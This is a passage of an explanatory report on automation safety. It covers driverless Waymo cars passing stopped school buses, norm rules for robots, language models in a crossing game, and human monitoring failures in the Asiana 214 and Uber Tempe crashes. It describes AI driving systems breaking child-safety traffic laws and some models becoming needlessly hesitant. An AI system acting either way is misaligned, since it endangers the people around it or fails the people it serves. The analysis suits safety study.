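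The video of the collision had more than 26 million views in less than two weeks, and some viewers accused Chaney of staging it or sent him death threats. He asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. Serve said it would make improvements in response to the incident.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo went round a stopped bus in Atlanta. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

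Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form companies use to notify the regulator of a defect. As a courtesy, Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road, breaking a law that protects children.

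Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that they no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The low crash rates described earlier are compatible with this defect because crash counts exclude cars that illegally pass a bus without hitting anyone.

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars, and Atlanta's schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. A letter citing the 19 incidents asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the usual pick-up and drop-off times. NHTSA then asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

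The November update did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The update could hardly have prevented this, because the software had stopped the car correctly and the helper gave the wrong answer. In March, the board listed its investigation as open.

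On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, and that it would examine what caused these later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. It has not found that the remedy failed. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but citations can fall faster than violations, because someone has to record a violation and pursue it before a citation is issued.

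Waymo's cars have also failed to obey other signals that human drivers are supposed to respect. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had recalled 4,488 vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California banned its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. When it filed the recalls, it had fixed one of the two defects and was still working on the other.

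### Writing the rules down

One way to make a robot follow norms is to give it explicit rules. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) explains this with the example of a kitchen robot asked for something to cut a tomato with.

1. The robot has a rule that an object with a sharp edge, in a kitchen, can cut. The rule has a confidence of 0.8.
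2. The camera identifies a sharp edge with a confidence of 0.95, and the robot is certain that it is in a kitchen. The confidence that the knife will do is then 0.95 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.76.
3. Other rules govern the grip. The robot should normally hold the blade and offer the handle, but it may hold the handle if the blade is dirty.
4. Before each action, the robot compares its plan with situations stored in memory. If the closest match is morally unacceptable, it changes the plan and checks again.

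In the example, the robot plans to approach the person from behind without warning. The closest match, with a similarity score of 0.4465, is an attack with a baseball bat. The robot therefore adds a spoken warning, and the closest match becomes a cook who warns others while carrying a hot saucepan behind them.

An engineer can read such rules and see why the robot acted as it did, which is valuable after an accident. But in the first comparison, a surprise gift of flowers scored 0.4285, only 0.018 below the baseball bat. If the flowers had scored higher, the check would have approved carrying a knife up behind someone without warning. The example demonstrates the mechanism in a single invented kitchen and does not test how often it chooses correctly.

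### Putting a price on rudeness

Robots that move through crowds more often treat norm violations as penalties. The planner adds up the penalties for each of many possible paths and picks the path with the lowest total. Londoño and colleagues list typical factors, including a short route, people's personal space, passing on the right, a normal speed and facing the direction of travel.

A simple version is

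cost = *L* + *wP*

where *L* is the length of the path in metres, *P* is how far the path intrudes into a person's 1.2-metre personal space, and *w* is the weight the designer gives to intrusion. Suppose the direct path is 10 metres long and passes 0.5 metres from someone, so *P* is 0.7. A detour of 11.5 metres avoids the intrusion (all these figures are invented).

- If *w* = 2, the direct path costs 10 + 1.4 = 11.4, so the robot brushes past.
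- If *w* = 3, the direct path costs 10 + 2.1 = 12.1, so the robot goes round.

The designer's choice of *w* determines how polite the robot is, but at any value the robot will intrude on someone's personal space if the detour is long enough. That is reasonable for personal distance, because people also squeeze past each other in narrow corridors. The same trade-off would be unacceptable at a stopped school bus, where the robot should wait however long the delay. Rules that protect people from serious injury should be fixed constraints, and the robot should weigh politeness against time only among the actions those rules allow.

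Cost functions are also harder to write for a robot arm than for a robot on wheels, because a wheeled robot's path is a line on a floor plan, while an arm has many joints and can offend or alarm people with its posture as well as its position. Londoño and colleagues therefore propose that robots learn what *not* to do, for instance from people who push the arm away when it makes them uncomfortable. They argue that people find it easier to recognise antisocial behaviour than to define ideal behaviour. The argument is persuasive for politeness, but learning this way would be unacceptable for anything dangerous, since the robot has to make the mistake before someone can correct it.

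### Learning norms from people

Large AI models trained on text, images and video absorb some knowledge of norms. Rezaei and colleagues tested this knowledge in 2025 with 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on 1,077 first-person video clips. For each question, a model had to choose the most appropriate of five next actions and the best justification for it, then list every sensible action. Two people checked each answer.

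| | Action and justification both correct |
|---|---|
| People | 92.4% |
| Best model with video (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 53.7% |
| Same model without video or description | 22.1% |
| Always choosing the same option | 25.3% |

More than 70 per cent of the errors came from poor reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25 per cent from misperceiving the scene. The models did better on safety than on communicating their intentions. Developers have replaced these models several times since, so the scores do not show what current models can do. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can choose the right answer from a list, not that a robot can act on that answer before the person has moved.

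Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that problem by putting five newer language models, mostly small and fast versions, into recorded rounds of the crossing game. Without guidance on norms, three models had a higher estimated risk of collision than people but did not cross first more often. A fourth took more risks than people and crossed first more often, and the fifth was safer but too hesitant.

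The researchers then drew three principles from the human rounds and added them to the models' instructions. First, the outcome should become predictable early. Second, the players' attitudes should be complementary, with one claiming priority and the other yielding. Third, whoever has the advantage, for example by being closer to the crossing, should usually go first.

The researchers expressed attitudes as angles, from 0° for a player who cares only about their own score to 90° for one who cares only about the other's. In good rounds, the two angles added up to about 90°. If the vehicle is at 15° and the pedestrian at 75°, the vehicle goes and the pedestrian waits. If both are at 20°, they both race for the crossing, and if both are at 80°, they both wait.

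All five models coordinated better with these principles. In live play against people, a small model trained on the principles scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy, and 43 per cent more than two people playing each other. This is strong evidence that norms learned from people can improve coordination, at least in a keyboard game where the only penalty for a collision is lost points.

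The third principle could be dangerous on a real road. Even from equal starting positions, the vehicle was more likely to cross first, presumably because the pedestrian risked greater harm. A car trained on this norm would learn that pedestrians give way to anything that can hurt them. The designer should override the norm at crossings where pedestrians have priority.

Learning from drivers has the same weakness. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. A system that copied the traffic on that street would have learned to pass stopped school buses.

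### When following the rules causes trouble

A robot can also surprise people by obeying a rule that most of them break. On a street where most drivers pass a stopped bus, the driver behind an autonomous car may not expect it to stop. The car should still stop, but it should brake early and gently so that others have time to react.

Caution is harder to justify when no law is involved. When Yang and colleagues told their models to prioritize avoiding collisions over crossing first, the estimated collision risk fell, but the models became much more hesitant than people. On a real road, a car that keeps waiting can confuse a pedestrian who is waiting for it to go, and an impatient driver behind may try to overtake.

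Norms also differ between people. Londoño and colleagues suggest that an older person might find a movement impatient while a younger one finds it lazy, and they conclude that no single set of movements will suit everyone. They want robots to adapt, but a robot that uses someone's age or sex to predict what they will tolerate could easily act on a stereotype. Co-workers can choose a setting instead, but passers-by can't, so a pavement robot needs defaults that work for the people least able to adapt, such as those using wheelchairs, canes or guide dogs.

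Sometimes a robot should break a norm on purpose. People dislike a robot that comes up behind them, but Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz point out that they would probably accept a push from behind if it got them out of the way of a car. Lawyers call this presumed consent, which means that the person has not agreed, but the one acting reasonably believes they would if there were time to ask. In one of the paper's legal examples, someone pushes a child out of traffic, breaking the child's arm, but is not liable.

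For a robot, that belief depends on how often its sensors are wrong. Suppose a robot meets one real emergency in 10,000 hours but falsely detects one every 1,000 hours (again invented figures). If it pushed someone each time, it would push ten people needlessly for every one it rescued, and some of them could break bones. A loud warning also breaks a norm, but a false one only frightens people. The robot should therefore shout on fairly weak evidence and push only when an emergency is almost certain and a warning would come too late.

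## Why do people monitor automation poorly?

People monitor automation poorly mainly because it works nearly all the time. Someone who watches for hours and sees nothing go wrong checks less often, loses track of what the machine is doing and gets little practice at doing the task manually. The problem is worst when the person has no active part in the task or also has other work to do.

### Pilot monitoring

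A two-pilot crew divides its work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring usually talks to air traffic control, moves the flaps and landing gear when asked, and checks the aircraft's speed, height and path as well as the other pilot's actions. These roles do not depend on rank, so a captain can monitor while a first officer flies and still be in command.

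Pilots do much of this checking aloud. The pilot flying is supposed to announce a change of autopilot mode so that the other pilot can confirm it on the display. During an approach, the pilot monitoring calls out certain heights and any deviation, for example by saying "speed". Airlines also set a height by which the aircraft must be on a stable path, at the right speed and with suitable engine thrust. If it isn't, the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

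Automation changes the job of the pilot flying more than that of the pilot monitoring. With the autopilot steering and an autothrottle adjusting the engines, the pilot flying chooses targets and modes and then mostly watches. The pilot monitoring now has to monitor the aircraft, the automation and the pilot flying.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the problems with its human operators worse. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument about taking over runs as follows:

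1. Designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including the rare abnormal cases.
2. Manual skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the practised operator may control it like a beginner.
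3. Knowledge fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
4. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an alarm has no such time.
5. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong. The job then requires more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice.

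Suppose an operator has to step in once every 500 hours that a machine runs (an invented figure). Someone who works 1,500 hours a year then gets three chances to practise annually. If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable, that falls to about one every three years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would not have.

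A company automates certain decisions because a computer makes them faster than a person and takes more into account. The person monitoring the computer therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the company had automated the decisions on the grounds that human judgement was not good enough.

That claim is too strong as a general rule, because a passenger can see that a car is heading for a wall without knowing how its steering software works. It is much more convincing for subtle errors, especially when the automation hides them. In Bainbridge's example, a controller keeps compensating for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control.

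### Four ways to miss a failure

People often use "complacency" for any failure to notice what a machine is doing, but at least four different things can go wrong.

| Problem | What happens | Example in a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of vigilance | Attention fades during a long watch with few events | A pilot looks at the altimeter without taking in the reading |
| Complacency | The person checks too seldom because the system has been reliable | A pilot does paperwork and assumes the autopilot will level off |
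| Loss of situation awareness | The person's picture of the situation is out of date | A pilot believes the aircraft is on the correct path when it is below it |
| Mode confusion | The person thinks the machine is in a different mode | A pilot expects the autothrottle to hold the speed after it has stopped doing so |

One problem can lead to another, but they need different remedies. A rest break may restore vigilance, but it won't help a pilot who has misunderstood what an automation mode does.

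The classic evidence on vigilance comes from Mackworth's laboratory studies, published in 1950. Bainbridge concluded from them that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Real watchkeepers have more to do than watch one display, but the other work doesn't always help them monitor. Casner and Schooler (2015) studied pilots' monitoring in a simulator and concluded that diligence, distraction and daydreaming could all lead to failures. A diligent pilot can miss something by concentrating on another part of the job.

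Some of what looks like complacency is sensible, because checking a dependable instrument less often leaves more time for the others. But people may check it too rarely, particularly when they have never seen it fail.

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that people can monitor automation, but neglect it when its reliability is constant and other tasks need their attention, as is normal in a cockpit.

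The amount of automation also matters. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that more automation generally improved performance while the system worked, but made people worse at coping when it failed and reduced their situation awareness. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off using Mica Endsley's term, the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more reliable, its operator becomes less aware of its state and less able to step in. In an invented example, a machine fails 100 times in a million hours and its operator misses 10 per cent of the failures. If engineers reduce the failures to 20, but the operator becomes less attentive and misses 40 per cent, the number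 of missed failures falls only from 10 to 8.

- before: 100 × 0.10 = 10 uncorrected failures
- after: 20 × 0.40 = 8 uncorrected failures

The machine is five times as reliable, yet uncorrected failures fall by only a fifth. The new arrangement is still safer than the old one, but it would be wrong to expect a fivefold improvement because a person is watching.

In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, NASA's Neogi, Graydon and colleagues object to the common claim that people are inherently bad at monitoring. They point out that Fitts's report, which is usually cited for this claim, called people poor *passive* monitors. Some poor performance comes from limits that no design can remove, and some from tools and tasks that suit people badly. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues supports this distinction, since people did the same kind of monitoring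 well or badly depending on what else they had to do.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 were seriously injured. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, an account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this sequence:

1. The aircraft was too high. Air traffic control had told the crew to keep to 180 knots until 5 nautical miles from the runway, and the crew mismanaged the descent.
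2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to a preselected altitude. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb.
3. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.
4. The pilot flying then lowered the nose. The aircraft descended with its engines idling and no automatic system maintaining its speed.

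Neither pilot noticed the change to HOLD, nor did a third crew member who was observing. The pilot flying had not called out the selection of flight level change, according to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation on the accident. AIN's *Asiana 214* says the pilot monitoring probably missed the change because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough for the next flap setting. Switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to controlling the speed even if nobody had noticed the mistake, but the crew never had both off together.

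Asiana required approaches to be stable at 500 feet. At that height, the airspeed looked right at 137 knots, and the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path. But the speed was falling rapidly, the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. At that rate it was 25 seconds from the ground. The crew should have gone around. They became aware of the low speed and path at about 200 feet but did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer complete one. The call of "speed" came at 90 feet, when the airspeed was down to 110 knots.

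The accident is a clear case of mode confusion, but that doesn't fully explain it, because the pilots had airspeed indicators in front of them whatever the autothrottle was doing. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, high workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, but we can't tell from a single accident how much each contributed.

Asiana put more of the blame on the design. GBH (2014) reports the airline's argument that the pilots reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that it should have done so even in HOLD. The airline had an obvious interest in saying this, but the NTSB also listed the system's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, among the contributing factors. Pilots of the 777 already called the problem the "FLCH trap", according to AirlineReporter (2014). A manufacturer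 can warn pilots about a known problem like this or remove it, and the NTSB recommended that Boeing explain it in the manual and develop a better low-speed warning.

The three people in the cockpit gave less protection than three independent watchers would have. If independent watchers each missed one failure in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. People in the same cockpit are not independent, because they may have had the same training, be equally tired after a long flight, and believe the same wrong thing about the autothrottle. The pilot monitoring was also the instructor, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes, and so had to teach and supervise as well as monitor.

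### The Uber car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system, had approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the system, with no colleague to notice what she missed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

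| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its path and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
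| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over as the driver steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Whenever the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

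The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. When the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before the collision, it was 74 metres from the point of impact. At 20 metres per second, braking hard at 9 metres per second squared, it needed 20² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 22 metres to stop. That left 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to react, which is within the NTSB's range. By the time Vasquez looked up, the car had about 18 metres left and would have needed about 20 to stop, even if she had braked at once.

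Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

The NTSB described this long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because putting on a television programme, as Vasquez did, is a deliberate breach of the rules rather than a gradual loss of attention. Complacency may explain why doing so seemed safe. Other Uber drivers also broke the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company's video checks caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. Uber seldom checked unless somebody had reported a problem, so the real number was probably higher.

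Uber had made several choices that left little to protect a pedestrian if the driver was not watching:

- About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. General Motors' Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019).
- It disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands.
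- It suppressed emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, without alerting the driver when the second began. If its permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.
- It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash.

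Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the car's emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a separate track test by Thatcham Research also found that a standard car would have avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez, originally charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years'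 supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that the television programme was playing on the passenger seat. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

### Who answers for the machine?

A pilot who delegates a task to the autopilot stays responsible for the flight. Similarly, Uber's software in Tempe had the authority to steer and brake, but Vasquez was responsible for what it did. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority–responsibility mismatch. When a designer gives a task to a machine but leaves the responsibility with a person, that person has to monitor the machine, which may be harder than doing the task.

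Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, cite Elish when they warn that people often take most of the blame for accidents with poorly designed systems.

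Tempe fits this description in part. The only person convicted, Vasquez, was the one with the least influence over how Uber designed and staffed its tests. At sentencing, the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer said that such a crash had been a matter of time with only one employee in the car. But Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake pedal and enough time, so it seems fair to hold her responsible for not looking and Uber responsible for a system in which one person's inattention could kill someone. The NTSB's findings are close to this division, although the agency does not determine legal liability.

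Saghafian and colleagues say that overseers need both enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing and the power to intervene. This is a practical test of whether an operator can fairly be held responsible. Vasquez had the power to intervene and some of the knowledge, since she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, but nothing in the car indicated that the software kept changing how it classified Herzberg. The Asiana pilots could have added thrust at any moment, but they did not know that they needed to.

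### What helps?

Bainbridge recommended more practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, train on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Neogi and colleagues cite figures that support this, drawn from major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of these incidents, and in over 45 per cent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. People can therefore rescue a failing system in ways its designers did not plan, but the figures cover only successes, so they do not measure how often pilots succeed.

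Training probably improves skill more than attention. Vasquez had trained for at least three weeks, including closed-track exercises with motorised dummies, and the NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a factor.

Experiments suggest that giving people a more active part can help or hinder them. Bainbridge describes experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, and more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency. Automation can therefore give busy people time to think, but it can also leave people with too little to do when they are less busy.

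That is a reason to adjust automation to the workload, an approach known as adaptive automation. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses it as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation and reduce the drawbacks. The person still has to know at each moment which tasks are theirs and which are automated, or the changes become another source of mode confusion.

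Extra work unrelated to the monitoring is likely to make people monitor worse. In the 1993 experiment, people monitored well when they had no other task. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Uber's drivers had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

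Simulator sessions with unexpected faults are a safer way to remind people that the machine can fail than making the automation fail more often. People in the same experiment did detect more failures when the automation's reliability varied, but Bainbridge had warned against adding artificial failures, arguing that operators would stop trusting the system.

Better displays could have helped the Asiana crew, who needed to know that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed. But a display works only if people look at it, and Bainbridge doubted that operators would watch a screen for a failure that rarely happens. Sound or touch can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. The review by Saghafian and colleagues cites research on automated vehicles in which vibrations against the body directed attention more effectively than sounds or lights, but it does not give the size of the effect.

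After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited each driver to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two. Two hours is still four times as long as Mackworth's half-hour, although a busy street offers more to look at than a laboratory display. The company also added a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

Automation could also show how uncertain it is, as Sellen and Horvitz recommend for AI systems, so that people know when to check. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg for about four seconds without alerting Vasquez. A warning at the start of that period would have given an attentive driver enough time to brake. Nobody has shown that it would have worked for a driver watching television, who would first have had to look up and understand the scene. The system would also have to avoid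 warning about every ambiguous shape beside the road, because drivers who hear dozens of needless warnings on each trip will soon stop looking up.

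## Can a machine tell that a pilot or driver is unfit to control?

A machine can usually detect when a driver has looked away or closed their eyes, and it can detect when a pilot has stopped answering prompts. No existing system reliably detects every kind of illness, exhaustion or confusion that makes someone unfit to control a vehicle. Operator-state monitoring uses sensors to measure a pilot or driver, and software to assess whether that person is alert and able to act. In cars, it is mainly used to counter drivers' poor attention to automation. Aircraft manufacturers hope it could help replace an airliner's second pilot for part of a flight.

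### Four kinds of unfitness

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, defines incapacitation as any reduction in medical fitness that is likely to jeopardise flight safety. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) describes it on two scales, from partial to total and from subtle to obvious. An epileptic seizure is total and obvious. A slight shortage of oxygen is subtle, because the pilot may talk normally but react slowly and judge badly. A distracted driver is attending to the wrong thing but is not incapacitated.

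| State | Most useful signals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Direction of gaze, position of the head | A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else |
| Drowsiness | Eyelid closure, long blinks, drifting steering | Steering reveals little when the car steers itself |
| Sudden incapacitation | Slumped head, unanswered prompts, loss of pulse | A loose pulse sensor can look like a stopped heart |
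| Subtle incapacitation | Illogical inputs, odd answers to questions | The pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time |

### From sensor to decision

Eyelid closure shows how a measurement becomes an alarm:

1. A camera films the face, often in infrared so that it works at night.
2. Software finds the eyelids in each image and measures the gap between them.
3. It calculates the percentage of time for which the eyes were mostly closed, a measure called PERCLOS.
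4. If the result passes a threshold, the system warns the person. If they do not respond, it raises a stronger alarm.

A common definition is

PERCLOS = (time with the eyelids at least 80% closed ÷ total time) × 100

Someone whose eyes are mostly closed for nine seconds out of a minute scores 15 per cent. A pilot who has collapsed with open eyes scores zero, so the system needs other signals.

Sunglasses, changing light and naturally drooping eyelids can all spoil eye measurements, according to Roelen and colleagues. A fixed camera also cannot track the eyes when the person turns away. A head-mounted tracker avoids that problem, but pilots would have to wear it for hours.

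Heart signals have similar trade-offs. Electrodes on the chest are the most accurate, but even talking can disturb the signal. A wristband is more comfortable but less accurate. To detect a change in the person's state, the software also needs a reference recording of about five minutes, made while the person sits still.

The simplest approach is to monitor what the person does. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor displays a message if the pilots have not used certain switches or the radio for a set time. Airbus was developing a similar system in the early 2000s, but a study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that pilot inputs alone were not enough to detect impairment from fatigue. Many trains have a "dead man's switch", which the driver has to operate regularly. Drivers can learn to do this out of habit, and in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, the foot pedal stayed pressed although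 the driver was incapacitated.

All these systems need a threshold for issuing a warning. If it is too low, the system gives many false warnings, and if it is too high, the warning comes too late. Roelen and colleagues write that a pilot may have been asleep, or dead, for several minutes before the software can report it reliably.

### How well does it work in cars?

In independent motorway tests reported by the American Automobile Association in 2022, camera systems alerted distracted drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average than systems using steering sensors. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings also covered the warnings and the car's emergency response, so they do not give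 a detection rate.

Warnings change what drivers do, though not always as intended. IIHS followed 14 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond quickly, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings, apparently because they had learned how the warnings worked. These cars mostly relied on steering-wheel sensors, and a camera might have been harder to get around.

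The evidence that monitoring prevents crashes is much weaker. Carmakers usually sell monitoring systems together with automatic braking or lane-keeping, which makes their separate effect hard to isolate in crash records. Drivers who look up more often are probably safer, but nobody can calculate how many lives this saves.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the strictest rules of the three. It has required drowsiness warnings in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system must work above 70 km/h, and manufacturers may base it on steering rather than a camera. In the approval test, it must detect on average more than 40 per cent of cases in which a driver is very sleepy, so a system that misses more than half of these cases can still pass.

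A separate EU rule on distraction has applied to new car types since July 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The car must warn a driver who keeps looking down, for instance at a phone, for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement for ordinary cars. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to write a rule on technology that prevents impaired driving, but the agency missed the November 2024 deadline. The agency has also used recalls, as in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to stop drivers misusing it.

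Euro NCAP, which tests new cars and publishes star ratings, can influence manufacturers because they want its highest rating, though it cannot require anything by law. Its 2026 scheme gives more credit for systems that track the eyes and head directly, and for cars that respond to the driver's condition.

### Privacy and the strain of being watched

EU car rules prohibit these systems from keeping more data than they need or sharing data with third parties, and require them to delete data immediately after processing. These rules protect private drivers fairly well if manufacturers comply, but airline pilots are harder to protect because their licences depend on medical fitness.

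Roelen and colleagues warn that European data-protection law, national medical confidentiality laws and pilots' refusal may together prevent vital signs from being monitored. They also cite research suggesting that medical examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. A sensor that could end a career might give pilots another reason to hide a problem, for instance by avoiding treatment that could explain an unusual reading.

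In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples of workers from other workplaces, Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring slightly increased stress, with a correlation of 0.11, and did not improve performance. Most of that monitoring measured how well people worked, so a camera that only detects closed eyes may be less stressful. An airline could reduce the stress further by promising never to use the images to discipline pilots.

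Pilots' objections also limit which sensors can be used. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, from a research project for the aviation regulator EASA, Zon and Roelen (2025) expect pilots to accept only non-invasive monitoring. The report therefore rules out using electrodes to record the heart's or brain's electrical activity, although these signals are among the most informative.

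### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and a monitoring system raises one false alarm in 10,000 hours (both rates are assumptions). In a million hours there will be

- real events: 1
- false alarms: 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

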